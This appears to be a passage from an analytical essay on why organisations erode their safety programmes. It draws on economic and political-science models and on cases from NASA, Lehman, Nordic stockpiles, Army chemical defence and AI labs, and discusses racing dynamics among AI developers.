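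Even an honest manager would learn very little from those years. A manager who initially thought the new risk was equally likely to be 1 or 3 per cent should end up only about 52 per cent confident in the lower figure. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take more than 140 years without a fire. A single fire in the first year should make the manager 75 per cent confident in the higher figure.

Politicians have the same difficulty when they decide whether to end an agency. *Political Learning from Rare Events* models them as learning from rare events before they take this costly and hard-to-reverse step.

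NASA fits this account well. It declared the Shuttle operational after four test flights, but a vehicle with a one-in-ten chance of killing its crew on each flight would complete four flights safely 66 per cent of the time. Four successes were therefore almost no evidence that the Shuttle was safe enough to need less checking.

Lehman doesn't fit nearly as well, because its risk limits visibly made the firm turn down deals, and executives knew roughly what those deals would have earned. The losses the limits prevented were harder to see, but Lehman could have estimated them by including property in its stress tests.

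NASA also had records showing the trend in O-ring damage before the Challenger disaster. Organisations can often find evidence of danger before a disaster, and whether they do depends partly on how much they spend on looking. AI developers try to find such evidence by testing their models for dangerous abilities, which is one reason why vaguer thresholds matter.

People's inability to see a programme's success also can't explain why Sweden gave up its grain stockpiles while Finland kept most of its reserves, because neither country had needed its stockpiles in a war for decades.

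### Paying for what is easy to measure

Managers might still look after something invisible if their jobs gave them no reason to neglect it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drop things the tests don't measure, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

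In the simplest version of the model, the employee divides effort between an unmeasured task and a measured one. Pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus, α, for each unit of measured output. The two tasks are equally tiring, so the burden on the employee depends only on total effort. The model also assumes that people don't dislike all work, so they will put in some effort for a fixed wage alone.

Without a bonus, employees don't care how they divide their effort between the measured and unmeasured tasks, so they follow the employer's wishes. Any bonus pays them only for time spent on the measured task, so they put all their effort into it.

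If the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to set α at zero and pay a flat wage. This is true even if the employee doesn't mind an uncertain income, although economists usually explain weak incentives by employees' dislike of that uncertainty.

The result is so stark because the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes. The case for a bonus is stronger if working on one task makes the other easier. For example, an engineer who studies a booster closely to build it faster may also find more of its faults.

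Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest ways to keep some strong incentives. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one person and the unmeasurable ones to another, who gets a flat wage. This is a good argument for an independent safety function, even if nobody is reckless or dishonest. When performance is hard to assess, employers can also restrict what people do with rules instead of relying on incentives.

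Lehman's limit on single deals was a rule of this kind. It restrained investment bankers whose incentives favoured bigger loans. Executives stopped enforcing the limit but left those incentives unchanged.

NASA was more careful in its 1996 Shuttle contract, which made the performance fee depend on safety. That was sensible if NASA could measure safety, but this is doubtful because its inspectors at Kennedy hardly ever formally rejected work.

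The theory should matter less in armies because they don't pay officers by output, though promotion can work like a bonus. American commanders in the 1990s gave chemical defence less attention than their ordinary missions, which makes sense if their superiors mostly judged them on those missions.

Vaughan's account of Challenger is a bigger problem for the theory. The engineers she describes weren't neglecting safety to earn a reward, so a different pay scheme probably wouldn't have changed their conclusions.

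### What voters reward

Voters also contribute to cuts in public programmes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares how American voters respond to federal spending before and after natural disasters. Preparedness spending includes flood protection and earthquake planning, while relief spending includes payments to farmers who lost their crops.

The study tested whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more money over the previous three years, using results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the roughly 3,100 US counties. It compared each county with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between counties. It also allowed for national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous result in each county.

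Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

This is harmful because, by Healy and Malhotra's estimates, preparedness spending saves more money than it costs. A 1 per cent increase over two election cycles was associated with about 0.105 per cent less damage in the next one. That is $49.4 million of damage avoided for $6.7 million spent, or about $7.37 for each dollar. Counting later years raises their estimate to about $15 per dollar, assuming 4 per cent interest and that the projects lose 6 per cent of their value each year. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million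 on preparedness.

The $15 figure is uncertain. Given the margin of error on the underlying estimate, the benefit in the first cycle could be anywhere from under $2 to about $13. The figure is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, so if officials had already picked the best ones, the next dollar would do less good. Still, preparedness looks worth the money across most of that range.

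Voters seem to have behaved this way because they like receiving money. They rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not relief spent on things like clearing debris. Timing doesn't explain much, because voters also ignored preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term.

Findings differ on what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises 2022 research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who concluded that voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators tend to think. Both findings could be right, since people may sincerely favour flood defences but not consider them when they vote. Either way, legislators who believe voters don't care about preparedness will spend too little on it.

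Finland partly avoided this problem by paying for its stockpiles outside the annual budget, so politicians didn't have to win votes for them.

Sweden has greatly increased spending on civil defence since 2018 without being attacked, which shows that politicians can fund preparedness before a disaster happens. But Swedes could watch a nearby war on television, which made the danger much easier to imagine than in 2004.

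Companies answer to customers instead of voters, and customers may reward protective measures even less. A voter benefits at least a little from a flood barrier. When Anthropic's classifiers block a biologist's harmless question, the biologist gets an annoying refusal, while the protection goes to everybody, including people who use a competitor's model.

### Too few defenders

Political scientists who study how governments end programmes have mostly stressed how hard it is. DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, attributed the shortage of research to a lack of examples, because ending programmes is unpleasant and politically difficult. An early count by Kaufman seemed to support this view, with only 27 terminations among 421 federal agencies. But it left out agencies created after 1923 and closed before 1973, so it mostly counted agencies that had survived.

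Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, got a very different answer by tracking all 426 agencies that were created between 1946 and 1997 and listed in the government's manual, excluding advisory bodies and a few other types. The government had terminated 251 of them by the end of 1997, or 59 per cent (the article gives 62 per cent). The risk of termination was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created.

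These findings conflict less than they seem to. Lewis counts an agency as dead if it loses its name, its place in the government and some of its functions, but another agency usually takes over much of its work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Governments seem fairly willing to abolish an organisation but reluctant to give up its work. The Army's plan for the Chemical Corps was similar, since on paper other branches would have done everything the Corps did.

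DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, listed saving money, inefficiency and political ideology as reasons for ending programmes, and thought ideology mattered most. Daniels (1994), in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, added a change in theory about how to provide a service. For example, research in the 1950s suggested that mental patients did better outside institutions, and reformers used it to argue for closing them. That is very close to a change of doctrine, and such changes can be improvements.

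An agency's survival depends partly on who defends it. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate* compares four agencies that Congress tried to abolish in the 1980s and 1990s. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes to an active network of organisations around it. The three that did not survive included the Office of Technology Assessment, which had warned in 1989 that NASA could expect to lose more Shuttles.

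Protective programmes are badly placed to build such networks because almost everyone benefits from them only a little. Few people benefit enough to write to a senator about them, except those who do the work or sell the equipment.

The 1974 air defence cuts are close to a natural experiment on this point, because the same doctrine threatened the Army's missile batteries and the Air National Guard's fighter squadrons at the same time. The Guard's supporters in Congress delayed some of its losses, while the Army closed its batteries early. The squadrons may have been more useful, since aircraft were still needed to police the skies under the new doctrine, but that doesn't explain why Congress stepped in only for the Guard.

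Finland seems to have created defenders for its stockpiles by giving companies seats on its supply agency's board and a part in the agency's work. The people who might have complained about the cost therefore knew what the stockpiles were for.

Powerful supporters can do little for a system that cannot do its job. Contractors, the Army and the Secretary of Defense all supported Safeguard, but Congress still closed it within months.

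Inside companies, the main defenders of a safety programme are often the staff who work on it, and they can leave. Leike and Kokotajlo drew far more public attention to OpenAI's safety work by resigning than they could have by staying, but their departures left fewer people inside the company to argue for it.

Some governments have deliberately made it easier to close agencies. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed "sunset" laws, under which an agency closes automatically unless legislators renew it. Daniels reports that these laws had ended 325 state bodies by January 1989. Sunset reviews are a reasonable way to remove unneeded boards, but they would put protective programmes at a disadvantage, because supporters would have to prove every few years that the programmes had prevented harm.

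### Racing

Even a company that understands all this may cut its precautions if it fears losing to a less careful competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this kind of competition. In the model, several teams race to build the first true AI, which would be so powerful that only the winner matters.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

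Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means talent matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to the team than letting an equally careful rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, they choose complete safety.

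If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety is then its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With μ set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

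The directions of the effects are more interesting than the percentages, which aren't forecasts because nobody knows the true value of μ or e. In this model, more teams and more enmity make disaster more likely, and so does more information, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team an extra reason to take risks.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out a great deal. Real teams have vague ideas about each other's abilities, dislike some rivals more than others and can react as the race goes on. Commenters in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, added that the model has no regulator and that a team may need some safety just to build something that works. The second objection seems right for ordinary faults but is weaker for dangers that appear only after a system is very capable.

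The incentive to be careful also depends on who suffers from an accident. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which precautions cost money and time but a team that skips them risks a setback, so it has a selfish reason to be careful. If a disaster would instead hit everyone, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, most of the harm falls on other people.

The claim about information is the most doubtful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms decide how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race at all if it is high. But hidden capabilities make a safe pace harder to maintain, presumably because neither firm can be sure that the other is holding back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues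 that racing may itself create such secrecy, which then also hampers public debate about the dangers.

Knowing a rival's position may tempt a company to cut corners on safety, but rivals who can't see each other's positions will struggle to keep any agreement to slow down. Which effect is bigger probably depends on whether such an agreement exists.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence. Players chose between safe and unsafe development, and unsafe choices helped them catch up. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. A game is very different from corporate decision-making, but Lehman behaved rather like the players who were behind. Fuld took more risk partly because he thought other banks were getting ahead.

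Anthropic's 2026 policy looks a lot like the version of the model in which everyone knows everyone's capabilities. One of the policy's conditions for delay applies only while Anthropic is clearly ahead, just as the leader in the model can take precautions only up to the size of its lead. The Mythos delay also fits the model, since Anthropic used part of its lead of several months to improve its safeguards.

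OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are harder to explain this way, because it had strong competitors when it stopped training. The July incident may have made the danger look high enough to justify stopping, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI may also have worried about regulators and lawsuits, or thought that stopping was right. The pauses were short, so they don't show that it would accept losing its place.

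If the model is roughly right, reducing enmity between companies should help more than asking each one to risk losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to companies that agree to share their profits. A company that gets part of the winner's profits has less to fear from losing.

Competition does not explain all of the cuts. Sweden was not competing with anyone when it got rid of its grain stocks, and the Army was not under pressure from a rival that was abolishing its own chemical corps faster.

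### What slowed or reversed the cuts

Laws mostly delayed the cuts. Without the law that protected the Chemical Corps, the Corps might have been abolished before the evidence about Soviet preparations arrived.

Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive action. Some of that difference may come from popularity, since an agency that could win a vote in Congress already had supporters there. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* also points out that Congress has closed several agencies whose structure it had written into law, although scholars have assumed that such agencies last.

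The law also did not help the Corps's school, and Sweden's agencies mostly neglected their legal duty to plan for war. Microsoft cut its reviews back to the legal minimum. Statutes seem to work best when they require someone to ask permission before ending a protection, and much less well when they require someone to keep it in good condition.

The theory supporting independent reporting lines is stronger than the evidence. These lines separate people rewarded for output from those who look for danger, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend. The study of American bank holding companies found somewhat lower risk where the chief risk officer had more standing. But Lehman's chief risk officer lost the argument over the limits while she still held the job, and NASA's safety engineers stayed silent in meetings about Columbia.

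The Columbia engineers also had no money of their own for tests. The US Navy's reactor programme gives its engineers real control, but how much this contributes to its safety record is unclear, because the programme also has a much narrower job than NASA.

Outside inspectors found problems in nearly every case, but this did not ensure that the problems were fixed. Lehman's regulators knew that it was over its limits and let it continue, and Congress's auditors kept finding serious weaknesses in chemical defence for a decade.

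The 2000 review of the Shuttle had more effect, but Goldin had ordered it after two close calls, so he already had a reason to listen. METR's staff at Anthropic are in a better position than most inspectors to find problems, but they can't order anyone to fix them.

Accidents changed more than any of these. The Hugging Face incident, for example, led OpenAI to pause training and extend its monitoring. The refinery example would lead us to expect this, because one fire provides as much evidence as decades without one. People may well also overreact to an accident, as NASA's managers later thought they had after Challenger.

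Learning from an accident also means suffering serious harm first, and the lesson came too late to help Lehman. The public bodies did better when they learned from other people's disasters. Governments decided to rebuild the Chemical Corps and Swedish civil defence before either had failed in a war. Close calls may be the least harmful source of evidence, but only if somebody records them as close calls, which NASA declined to do with the foam strike in October 2002.

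### Armies and companies

The main difference between the military and commercial cases is whether the rival was the threat being defended against. American and Swedish defences existed to counter the Soviet Union, so signs that it was getting stronger were a reason to restore protection. Lehman's safeguards were not meant to protect it from competitors, whose success its executives saw as a reason to take more risk.

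There are exceptions even among the military cases. McNamara saw the expected Soviet response as a reason not to build a missile defence. He was worried about wasted money and an arms race, and didn't think the United States would gain anything by being careless.

Armies also cut slowly and in public, whereas Lehman's executives stopped enforcing a risk limit without telling the board. OpenAI and Anthropic are in between, since they publish their frameworks but not how many people work on safety.

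OpenAI, however, changed its monitoring within weeks of an incident, while the Army needed years to rebuild its chemical defences. If a company really can rebuild within weeks, it can wait a little longer for evidence. Rebuilding that fast is more plausible for monitoring software than for a team of senior researchers who have gone to work elsewhere.

NASA belongs to neither group. It had no enemy whose progress would have justified more safety staff, and it relied on a contractor that kept part of the money it saved. Unlike most armies in peacetime, NASA had frequent practice. Every flight produced new evidence about the Shuttle, but NASA still missed the pattern in it twice.

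AI developers compete much as banks do, but a rival's AI could also hurt them directly. A company can protect its own users with better classifiers and guard its own model weights, but it can't do much about a dangerous model that someone else trains. This is why Amodei called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down.
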